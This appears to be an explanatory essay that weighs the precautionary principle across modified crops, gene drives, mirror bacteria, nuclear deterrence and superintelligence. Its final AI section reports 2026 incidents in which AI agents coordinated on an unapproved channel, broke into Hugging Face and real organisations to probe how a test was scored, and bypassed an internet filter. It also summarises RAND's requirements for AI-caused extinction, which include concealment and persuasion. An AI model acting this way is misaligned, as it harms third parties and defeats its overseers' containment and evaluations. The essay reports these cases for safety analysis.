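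The estimate assumes that the rice could have reached farmers in the early 2000s, and that opposition and regulation held it back. Both assumptions are doubtful. The first version, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not report a much better one until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was breeding a version that grew as well as local varieties. The benefit also depends on how many people would eat the rice. An earlier study of India by Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice would remove between 9% and 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency.

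Taleb and colleagues object that fortifying food can supply the vitamin without the unknown risks. If fortified food reaches the same children, refusing the rice does less harm than these estimates suggest.

Even the higher estimate doesn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose the rice would save 140,000 life-years a year, and extinction would take 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people. An expected-value reasoner would refuse the rice if it raised the annual chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2.3 million. That threshold is so low that a plausible route from the rice to human extinction would be a strong argument against it. Nobody has described such a route, and one seems unlikely because the nutrient the rice makes is already found in carrots.

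In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit on precautionary grounds and halted cultivation until government agencies submit proof of safety. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found the rice safe to eat. The court applied a strong burden of proof to a crop whose plausible harms are limited, and children may go without vitamin A in the meantime.

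### Europe's new rules for edited plants

The European Union, which has long been stricter about modified crops than most of the world, has relaxed its rules for some of them. *New genomic techniques* such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to adopt a regulation on plants made this way. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

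The regulation creates two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants much like conventional ones. NGT-2 plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can ban their cultivation. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) puts the dividing line at 20 genetic modifications. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides can't qualify for NGT-1, however few changes they have.

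Organic farmers may not use plants from either group, and bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. The reform creates no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

Europe now looks mainly at the finished plant rather than the method used to make it. The biologist Detlef Weigel supports this because he sees no scientific reason to treat a plant as a classic modified crop if its changes could have arisen naturally. Taleb and his co-authors would probably disagree, since they define genetic engineering as any targeted change to an organism's genes. The limit of 20 changes is a rough measure of danger at best, because a single change can matter more than 20 trivial ones. But much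 of the remaining opposition comes from concerns other than danger, such as patents. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, worries most that patents will give a few companies control over seeds.

### Gene drives

A modified crop spreads mainly because farmers plant it, while a *gene drive* spreads through a wild population by itself. An animal normally has a 50% chance of passing a particular copy of a gene to each of its offspring. A drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

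Suppose animals mate at random, and the drive always copies itself and does them no harm. If s is the share of chromosomes without the drive in one generation, the share in the next is s². A drive that starts on 1% of chromosomes will be on 28% after five generations, 92% after eight and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive which made females sterile had wiped out caged populations in fewer than a dozen generations. In the wild, such a drive could cross borders without the neighbouring country's consent, and nobody could reliably recall it. It might also harm animals that depend on the mosquitoes.

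But drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, so they can't spread through bacteria in this way. They also take several generations to spread, and in humans even the ideal drive above would need more than two centuries. The worst plausible result of a mosquito drive is the loss of a species and some lasting ecological damage, not the end of civilisation.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 60,000 more deaths. A ban is therefore hard to defend on either precautionary or expected-value grounds, but a careful sequence of trials is defensible. Researchers can begin with sterile mosquitoes, then test gene drives designed to fade out after a few generations.

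In 2018 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity took a similar position. They did not impose a moratorium but called for a precautionary approach, with a risk assessment for each release and, where appropriate, the consent of local communities. National governments can still be stricter. In August 2025 Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research group that had begun by releasing modified mosquitoes without gene drives.

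### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists think it would take at least another decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell without strong evidence that it would be safe. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards making one herself.

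They worry that immune defences in people, other animals and plants might fail against mirror bacteria, because those defences recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and evolved to fit ordinary ones. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food in the wild, it might spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in many species, including crops. Modified crops lack this kind of route to ruin.

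Any of these steps might be wrong. A mirror bacterium might starve, for example, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, although the scientists think there are enough nutrients with no handedness to keep some of these bacteria alive. Building one to find out would create the danger in question. Researchers can still learn a lot, with less risk, by studying how the immune system responds to single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

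People would lose little by never making mirror bacteria. Mirror proteins might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make smaller ones without a living cell. The bacteria's main practical benefit would be making such molecules more cheaply. If that benefit were worth 1,000 lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill 4 billion people, the benefit would justify an annual risk of at most 1 in 4 million, and no one could show today that the risk is that low.

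In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but the recommendation is not legally binding. Scientists still disagree about how early research toward mirror cells should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help chemists make larger mirror drugs, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell.

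### Which features make precaution persuasive?

| Organism | Route to human ruin | Could people undo a mistake? | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant bacteria in 1974 | Speculative | Perhaps not, if they spread widely | Some months of research |
| Modified crops | None that biologists find plausible | Usually, though genes may persist in wild plants | Better harvests and nutrition |
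| Malaria gene drives | None known | Not reliably | Possibly tens of thousands of lives a year |
| Mirror bacteria | Plausible but unproven | Probably not | Cheaper production of some drugs |

Mirror bacteria stand out among the four cases because they meet Gardiner's conditions for maximin almost perfectly. A plausible worst case threatens humanity as a whole, nobody can give a reliable probability for it, and we would give up little by not making them. Modified crops fail his test of plausibility, and malaria drives fail the condition that people should care little about what they give up. The deciding feature can't be irreversibility, because a gene drive might be as hard to recall as a mirror bacterium, or the use of genetic engineering, because all four cases involve it.

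Acting early also helps. Berg thought Asilomar succeeded partly because scientists raised the alarm about their own work and settled the rules before opposing sides became entrenched. He doubted that this approach could resolve the dispute over modified crops, where companies have money at stake and opponents have deep ethical objections. No company sells anything made by a mirror bacterium, and some of the people best placed to build one have asked others not to, so a ban would be much easier to agree on now than after an industry had developed.

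## Does precaution fit nuclear war?

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so people can avoid that danger by not building one. Nuclear weapons, however, have existed since 1945, and nine countries now own about 12,000 of them. A government that keeps its weapons risks nuclear war, but if it gives them up while a rival keeps its own, it risks attack or blackmail. Requiring proof of safety is little help in choosing between these policies, because nobody could prove that either is safe.

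In the 1980s, philosophers debated whether a country, usually the United States, should rely on *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, or disarm unilaterally. They weighed the risk of all-out nuclear war against the risk of Soviet domination. Many of them considered nuclear war the worse disaster, but thought it was less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be under disarmament.

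### Refusing to gamble

In *The fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) made the best-known argument that extinction is unlike any other risk. He asks readers to picture two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive and their descendants may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity ends without anyone dying early. Extinction by nuclear war would combine mass death with the loss of all future generations, and Schell thinks the second loss is in a sense the larger one.

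Schell treats the stake as infinite because extinction would end every human purpose. Even a small risk of it is then infinitely serious, since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He grants that possible and certain extinction are very different scientifically, but considers them morally the same. He therefore argues that people should deal with nuclear weapons as though they knew that using them would end the species.

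Treating the stakes as infinite causes the same problem here as it did for Taleb and colleagues, because every policy leaves some chance of extinction. Schell's conclusion also leaves open the main question, which is whether deterrence or disarmament makes nuclear war less likely. We would still have to answer that even if we knew that such a war would kill everyone.

Goodin (1995), in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, tries to make the case for disarmament without relying on probabilities. Defenders of deterrence admit that it may fail but claim that failure is unlikely. Goodin objects that they have no sound basis for this claim, since there is no series of similar cases to count. He would instead decide by what is possible. Two countries cannot fight a two-sided nuclear war if one of them has no nuclear weapons, whereas under deterrence such a war is always possible. He accepts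 that policymakers must live with some uncertainty, but not that they should give up on certainties "even where they can reasonably be sought".

Disarmament provides this certainty only if the country stays disarmed. Rendall (2007) points out in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* that states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict, and that a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. Two rivals rushing to rebuild their arsenals during a crisis might be in more danger than if they had never disarmed.

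### Counting deaths and counting disasters

The philosopher Douglas Lackey also favoured disarmament, but he argued from expected value. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) summarises the case he had published three years earlier. He estimated that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives lost, deterrence is better only if an attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a war under deterrence, and Lackey did not believe it would be.

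Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence. He thought people could rank the possible outcomes by probability and by severity, but could not put reliable figures on either. For such cases he proposed a *disaster avoidance principle*: "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence" (quoted in McMahan 1986, *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*). War and domination both count as disasters. Kavka considered domination after disarmament more likely than war under deterrence, so he preferred deterrence even though war would be worse than domination.

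The figures below are invented and cover thirty years. An all-out war has a value of −1,500 and domination −100, which keeps Lackey's ratio. Domination includes any limited nuclear strikes the rival uses to achieve it. Avoiding both has a value of 0.

| | Deterrence | One-sided disarmament | Better option | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of all-out war | 5% | 0% | | |
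| Chance of domination | 1% | 30% | | |
| Expected value | −76 | −30 | Disarmament | A chance of war under deterrence below about 1.9% |
| Worst outcome (maximin) | −1,500 | −100 | Disarmament | Any chance of all-out war after disarming, which makes it a tie |
| Chance of any disaster (Kavka) | 6% | 30% | Deterrence | A chance of domination after disarming below 6% |

Which policy has the higher expected value also depends on how bad Soviet domination would be. If it were more than about 17% as bad as all-out war, deterrence would have the higher expected value. McMahan thought that most people would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already living under it did, and that any government formed after a nuclear war would be authoritarian anyway.

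Kavka's rule does not account for how much worse one disaster is than the other. If the war in the table meant extinction and had a value of minus a billion, his rule would still favour deterrence. McMahan also doubts that people can apply the rule with rankings alone. In the table, deterrence has a lower risk of war (5%) than disarmament has of domination (30%), but a higher risk of domination (1%) than disarmament has of war (0%). Someone who knew only these rankings could not tell which policy had the lower total risk of disaster, so applying the rule requires numerical probabilities, which Kavka thought nobody had.

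McMahan prefers a different rule, under which a policy is better if it lowers the chance of a much worse disaster, unless it raises the chance of a lesser one by significantly more. On the figures in the table, this rule wouldn't support disarmament, which lowers the risk of war by 5 points and raises the risk of domination by 29. But McMahan also disagreed with Kavka about how rivals would behave, and expected a much smaller increase in the risk of domination. He thought Soviet nuclear threats would probably provoke the United States into rearming and frighten other countries into building their own weapons, and that the Soviet Union would have great trouble governing a large and hostile population. He also argued that strong conventional forces could deter an invasion of Western Europe.

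He claimed only that one-sided disarmament was better than deterrence as the superpowers then practised it, not that it was the best policy. A much smaller arsenal, kept only to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either.

### Did deterrence work, or were people lucky?

The break-even risk of 1.9% over thirty years is about 1 in 1,500 a year. The earlier example had ten near misses in 77 years. If each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk was about 1 in 770 a year, which is above break-even and favours disarmament. If each had a 0.1% chance, the risk was about 1 in 7,700 a year, which favours deterrence.

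Weiner (2023) writes that accounts of these incidents often suggest that deterrence "fails safe" because calm judgment prevails and technical safeguards work. Weiner contrasts this with the view of the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who thinks luck played a large part. The explanation greatly affects the estimate, because a near miss is evidence that the safeguards work if careful design stopped the false alarm, but evidence that the next alarm may end differently if one officer happened to doubt his screen. Historians can sometimes tell which explanation fits a particular incident.

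### What a small annual risk adds up to

Rendall considers 1% a year a reasonable guess for the risk of nuclear war over the Cold War as a whole, with much higher risks at some moments. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. By the accumulation formula, a constant risk of 1% a year gives a 50% chance of war within 69 years and a 63% chance within a century. Over a century, a risk of 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance, and 0.1% a year gives about 10%.

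Calculations like these have a poor reputation, partly because in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a statistical fact that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that they treat each year as independent, like a coin toss, when in human interactions one result can change the odds of the next. After the Cuban crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline.

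This is a good objection to assuming a constant risk. But even if people learn from each crisis, the total chance of war stays low only if the yearly risk falls fairly quickly. If the risk starts at 1% a year and each year's risk is 2% smaller than the last, the chance of a war at some point in the future is still about 39%.

Eighty years without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose someone thought in 1945 that the annual risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years is about 45% at the higher rate and 92% at the lower one, so she should now think the lower rate is about twice as likely as the higher. She should still put the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 27%.

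Rendall argues that the better deterrence works in the short run, the more it resembles exploitation of people who have no say. If deterrence makes war unlikely in any one lifetime, each generation benefits from the protection and will probably escape war itself. But the risk accumulates over generations, and a war would harm both the generation alive at the time and everyone after it. His argument depends on the danger lasting. A generation that used the time to reduce the danger would leave its descendants better off.

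Lackey raises the same complaint on behalf of people alive today. In 1985 only about a third of the world's population lived in countries that practised nuclear deterrence, but the smoke from a war would affect everyone. He supposed that a nuclear winter might kill 200 million people outside the United States, which is as many as American drivers would kill in 10,000 years at their rate of roughly 20,000 deaths a year. Unless deterrence could last longer than that without a catastrophe, it would kill more people in other countries per year, on average, than American drivers did.

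### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

In a large nuclear war, famine might kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send up soot, and any that reached the stratosphere would be above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. That soot could block sunlight for years and shorten or destroy growing seasons around the world.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues published estimates of this famine in *Nature Food*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Five of the amounts represented wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth represented a war between the United States and Russia.

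| War | Weapons | Soot, in million tonnes | Direct deaths | Famine deaths within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that survivors eat only what they need to stay alive. Most of the dead would be in countries that took no part in the war.

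The most disputed step is estimating the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate hardly changed. Scientists who had worked on the earlier estimates replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. A later study at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on the climate depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains.

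Xia and her colleagues also left out several ways people might adapt, such as planting cold-tolerant crops or making food from seaweed and wood. These could save many lives if governments were organised enough to use them. But the study also did not model shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. They found large gaps at every stage, from what would burn to how societies would cope, and called for better data and comparisons between models. They did not settle on a death toll.

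An expected-value reasoner has to count the famine even though the models disagree about it. If there is an even chance that the estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is right, and otherwise only the explosions kill people, the expected toll is still about 3 billion deaths. Doubt about soot matters less to the choice between policies than doubt about near misses, because the soot question changes the death toll by a factor of perhaps 15, while guesses about the chance of war differ by more than that.

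### Would anyone survive?

Even the worst of these famines would leave more than a billion people alive. Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries, although refugees and lost imports might undo some of that advantage. McMahan acknowledged in 1986 that most scientists considered extinction unlikely. Criticizing Schell in *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin argues that the case for a significant chance of extinction does not stand up to examination.

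The tournament's forecasts fit this view. Superforecasters put the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction at only about one in fifty, and specialists put it at about one in fifteen. Even if people survived, they might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, but there is very little evidence about how likely that is.

Schell's argument depends on extinction, which is the least certain part of the evidence, but the other arguments don't require it. McMahan thinks the survivors' descendants would be fewer and worse off, which is enough for his case. Even a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, the low end of the range of estimates for a conflict between the largest nuclear powers, would be far worse than almost anything else governments insure against.

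### Safer launch procedures and smaller arsenals

Deterrence and disarmament are hard to compare because each makes one disaster less likely and the other more likely. Some measures avoid this trade-off. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) regards some nuclear risk as unavoidable and abolition as a possible long-term goal. He thinks the moral task in the meantime is to work out how best to lower the risk.

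The clearest example of precaution is giving leaders more time to judge a warning of attack. Countries keep missiles ready to fire within minutes so that an enemy can't destroy them on the ground, but a president may then have to decide almost immediately whether a warning is real. In 1995 the launch of a Norwegian research rocket led Russia to activate the briefcases its leaders would use to order a nuclear attack. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that by concentrating on preventing a deliberate attack, governments have made an accidental one more likely, because they keep large arsenals, hold missiles on alert and regularly practise launches.

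A country with missiles on submarines can wait to confirm an attack before retaliating, because the submarines would survive a first strike. If it stops planning to launch on a warning alone, it reduces the chance of a mistaken war and still deters an attack. Expected value favours this change, and so does Kavka's rule, since the total chance of disaster falls. Strict maximin ranks the two policies equally, because an all-out war is still possible under both.

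Taking missiles off alert altogether is a little harder to defend. In a crisis, both sides might rush to put them back on alert, and whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping enough weapons at sea that finishing first would give no advantage.

If the six measures in the separate nuclear survey halved the risk of war, the expected value of deterrence in the invented example would improve from −76 to −38.5. Disarmament would still be slightly better, at −30. With a starting risk of 3%, halving it would bring deterrence to −23.5, and deterrence would have the higher expected value, in line with Kavka's view. Reducing the risk can therefore settle some of the disagreement about disarmament, as well as doing good in itself.

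Cutting the number of weapons reduces the damage if deterrence fails. Rendall argues that Russia and the United States should be able to deter each other at least as well with about 200 warheads each as with their present arsenals, because a state needs only enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage. He would prefer a limited war sooner to an unlimited one later. But a war with few weapons might not be limited in its effects. In the largest war between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues model, 500 weapons lead to 2.5 billion famine deaths. Even Rendall's combined 400 warheads might cause a global catastrophe if they struck cities, though they would be less likely to end civilisation than several thousand. Small arsenals also have to be hard to destroy, or they could tempt a rival to strike first.

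The trade-off remains even if the weapons are made less destructive. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, describes an accurate American bomb whose yield can be set far below that of the Hiroshima bomb. It would do much less damage around its target and kill fewer people, but leaders might also be more willing to use it. Nye calls this the usability paradox: a deterrent has to be usable enough for rivals to believe the threat, but not so usable that anyone is tempted to use it. If smaller weapons cut the deaths from each use to a tenth and doubled the chance of use, an expected-value reasoner would favor them. Kavka's rule would count against them if even a small nuclear strike were a disaster.

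### Arms control after New START

The United States and Russia agreed to limits of this kind in the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011. Each could deploy at most 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. They also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

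The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new, more modern treaty. The expiry left no legally binding limit on the two largest arsenals. Both countries can expand their arsenals fairly quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold.

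A successor would be harder to design than New START was. The philosophers of the 1980s usually imagined one rival, but American planners now worry about China and North Korea as well as Russia. Trump wants China to join the talks, but China has refused to accept limits until the United States and Russia make much deeper cuts. China has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each in the American and Russian stockpiles.

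Mutual limits avoid the main objection to one-sided disarmament, because neither side becomes easier to blackmail. Kavka defended deterrence but saw mutual disarmament as the best long-term aim. Inspections matter as much as the limits on weapon numbers, because when neither government can see what the other is building, cautious planners on both sides prepare for the worst case. Each side then builds more weapons, which makes the other's fears more reasonable. As a result, two countries that both follow a precautionary rule can end up in greater danger than either intended.

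## Does precaution fit advanced AI?

Nobody has yet built *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly more capable than people, so people can still decide not to build it, as they can with mirror bacteria. But several companies are trying to build it, and the United States and China each worry that the other will build it first, which makes the problem more like an arms race.

Gardiner's version of precaution applies when a catastrophe is plausible, nobody has reliable probabilities, and people could do without the gains they would give up. Extinction by AI would be irreversible, and a loss of control that left people alive might be too. Published probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of thousands, so nobody can claim to have a reliable one. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI could plausibly cause such a catastrophe and how much people would lose by waiting.

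### The case for a ban

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, sets out its case in steps. It first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest human professional to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can often make a system more powerful just by connecting more chips.

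MIRI then argues that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

If MIRI is right, nobody needs a precautionary principle to justify a ban, because an expected-value reasoner would refuse a technology that will probably kill everyone. But even if each step in its argument is very likely, the chance that all of them are true can be much lower. Four independent steps with a 90% chance each have a 66% chance of all being true. The evidence from Go is also limited, because science and politics offer nothing like Go's fixed rules, its clear winner, or the millions of practice games a program can play against itself.

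A precautionary argument can start from weaker premises. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to its *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports the work. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof of safety, and 5% supported the current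 fast, unregulated development.

The proposed ban on superintelligence follows the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to lift it. The statement calling for the ban would require scientific consensus on safety, which is an easier standard to meet than proof that no danger exists, but it doesn't define how broad the consensus must be. Public support is a separate requirement, because people may reject a technology that scientists consider safe. There is good reason to require it, since superintelligence would expose everyone to the danger, including people who never agreed to the risk.

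The ban could face the same circular problem as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, because scientists may be unable to agree that a system is safe without studying something very like it. The biologists at Asilomar addressed this problem by containing their experiments, so much depends on whether AI developers can contain what they build.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) makes a different case for precaution. He argues that general intelligence is itself dangerous, so even AI with the right goals would carry some of the risk. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans, after about 300,000 years, already face dangers of their own making. He concludes that people have a duty of caution, though he doesn't want AI research abandoned. The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak because it sets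 one species against a group of related species that happened to last, when most species without general intelligence have died out.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of how AI might cause human extinction. His team asked only whether AI could succeed if it tried. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested this against three possible routes to extinction.

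- **Nuclear war.** Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few weapons to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
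- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. Industry already knows how to make these gases, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to succeed: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could create AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

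Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study is sceptical about a danger that many leading AI researchers take seriously. Expert warnings don't explain how AI could cause extinction, but the study describes two routes that its authors could not rule out. Those routes are enough to pass a reasonable plausibility threshold, and they make the case for precaution stronger for AI than for modified crops, for which biologists have found no plausible route to ruin. The study also covers only extinction by known methods, not a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

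Vermeer still rejects a precautionary shutdown. He argues that it would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and that they in fact care a great deal. This is equivalent to Gardiner's condition about gains, so Vermeer disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly over what people would give up.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Rather than rely on such estimates, they want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include more secure software, a system for reporting incidents, and legal protection for employees who reveal dangers.

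They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. If everyone depended on two or three models, a flaw in one could also do damage everywhere at once. Taleb and his colleagues made a similar argument about planting a single crop over large areas.

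Resilience also has support among strategists. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making it a core element of national AI strategy. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. All of these would be worth doing even if AI never became a threat, so a government can justify them without estimating the odds of extinction.

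But resilience depends on survivors who can recover, so it mainly helps with lesser disasters. It can reduce the risk of extinction by closing off particular routes, such as a pathogen that nobody detects in time, but that would be less reassuring against an AI system that could look for others. Resilience and prohibition are mostly compatible, since a country can both secure its software and restrict superintelligence. They conflict mainly over whether to keep the most capable models in a few hands.

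### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. It ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

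Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. The breaches went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

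These incidents are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents met at most part of one of Vermeer's four requirements, by acting unnoticed for a while. No report suggests that they had harmful objectives, controlled dangerous physical systems or could have kept running without people. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could have expected breaches like these almost as confidently as someone who put it at 10%, so the incidents shouldn't change either estimate much.

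The incidents are more informative about containment. The agents attacked an outside organisation, apparently to understand a test, although nobody had given them that goal. MIRI fears a much larger version of this, in which a capable system harms people because they stand in the way of an unrelated goal. The incidents also happened during testing and training, so a rule requiring proof of safety only before public release would have come too late to prevent them. The experiments themselves need precautions, as research on dangerous pathogens does.

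Safety estimates that multiply the failure rates of separate agents also look less trustworthy now. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, we would expect about 12 to join, and the chance of 700 joining would be essentially zero. The agents shared information, so their failures were not independent.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones weighs extinction risk against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI raises everyone's consumption at an annual rate g but brings a constant annual extinction risk δ (delta). A planner decides how many years, T, to run the AI. If she then switches it off, people keep their gains and the risk ends.

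With today's consumption set at 1, people who survive end up with a consumption c of e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

where u is the utility of consumption. Running AI for slightly longer makes survivors richer but puts everything they have at risk a little longer. The two effects balance when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The left side measures how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 for people today, in line with the values of a statistical life that US agencies use. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

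The result depends heavily on risk aversion, η. The figures below follow from the formula when AI adds 10% a year to consumption and the extinction risk is 1% a year.

| Risk aversion (η) | Years of running AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The first two rows differ because η determines how much extra consumption can raise utility. When η is 2, utility is 6 today on this scale and can never exceed 7, so no increase in consumption could justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. When η is 1, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk.

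If the extinction risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. This is below 6, so the planner refuses to run AI at all, whichever row she prefers. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning therefore supports a ban once the annual risk is above about 1.7%, even when AI would make the economy grow by 10% a year.

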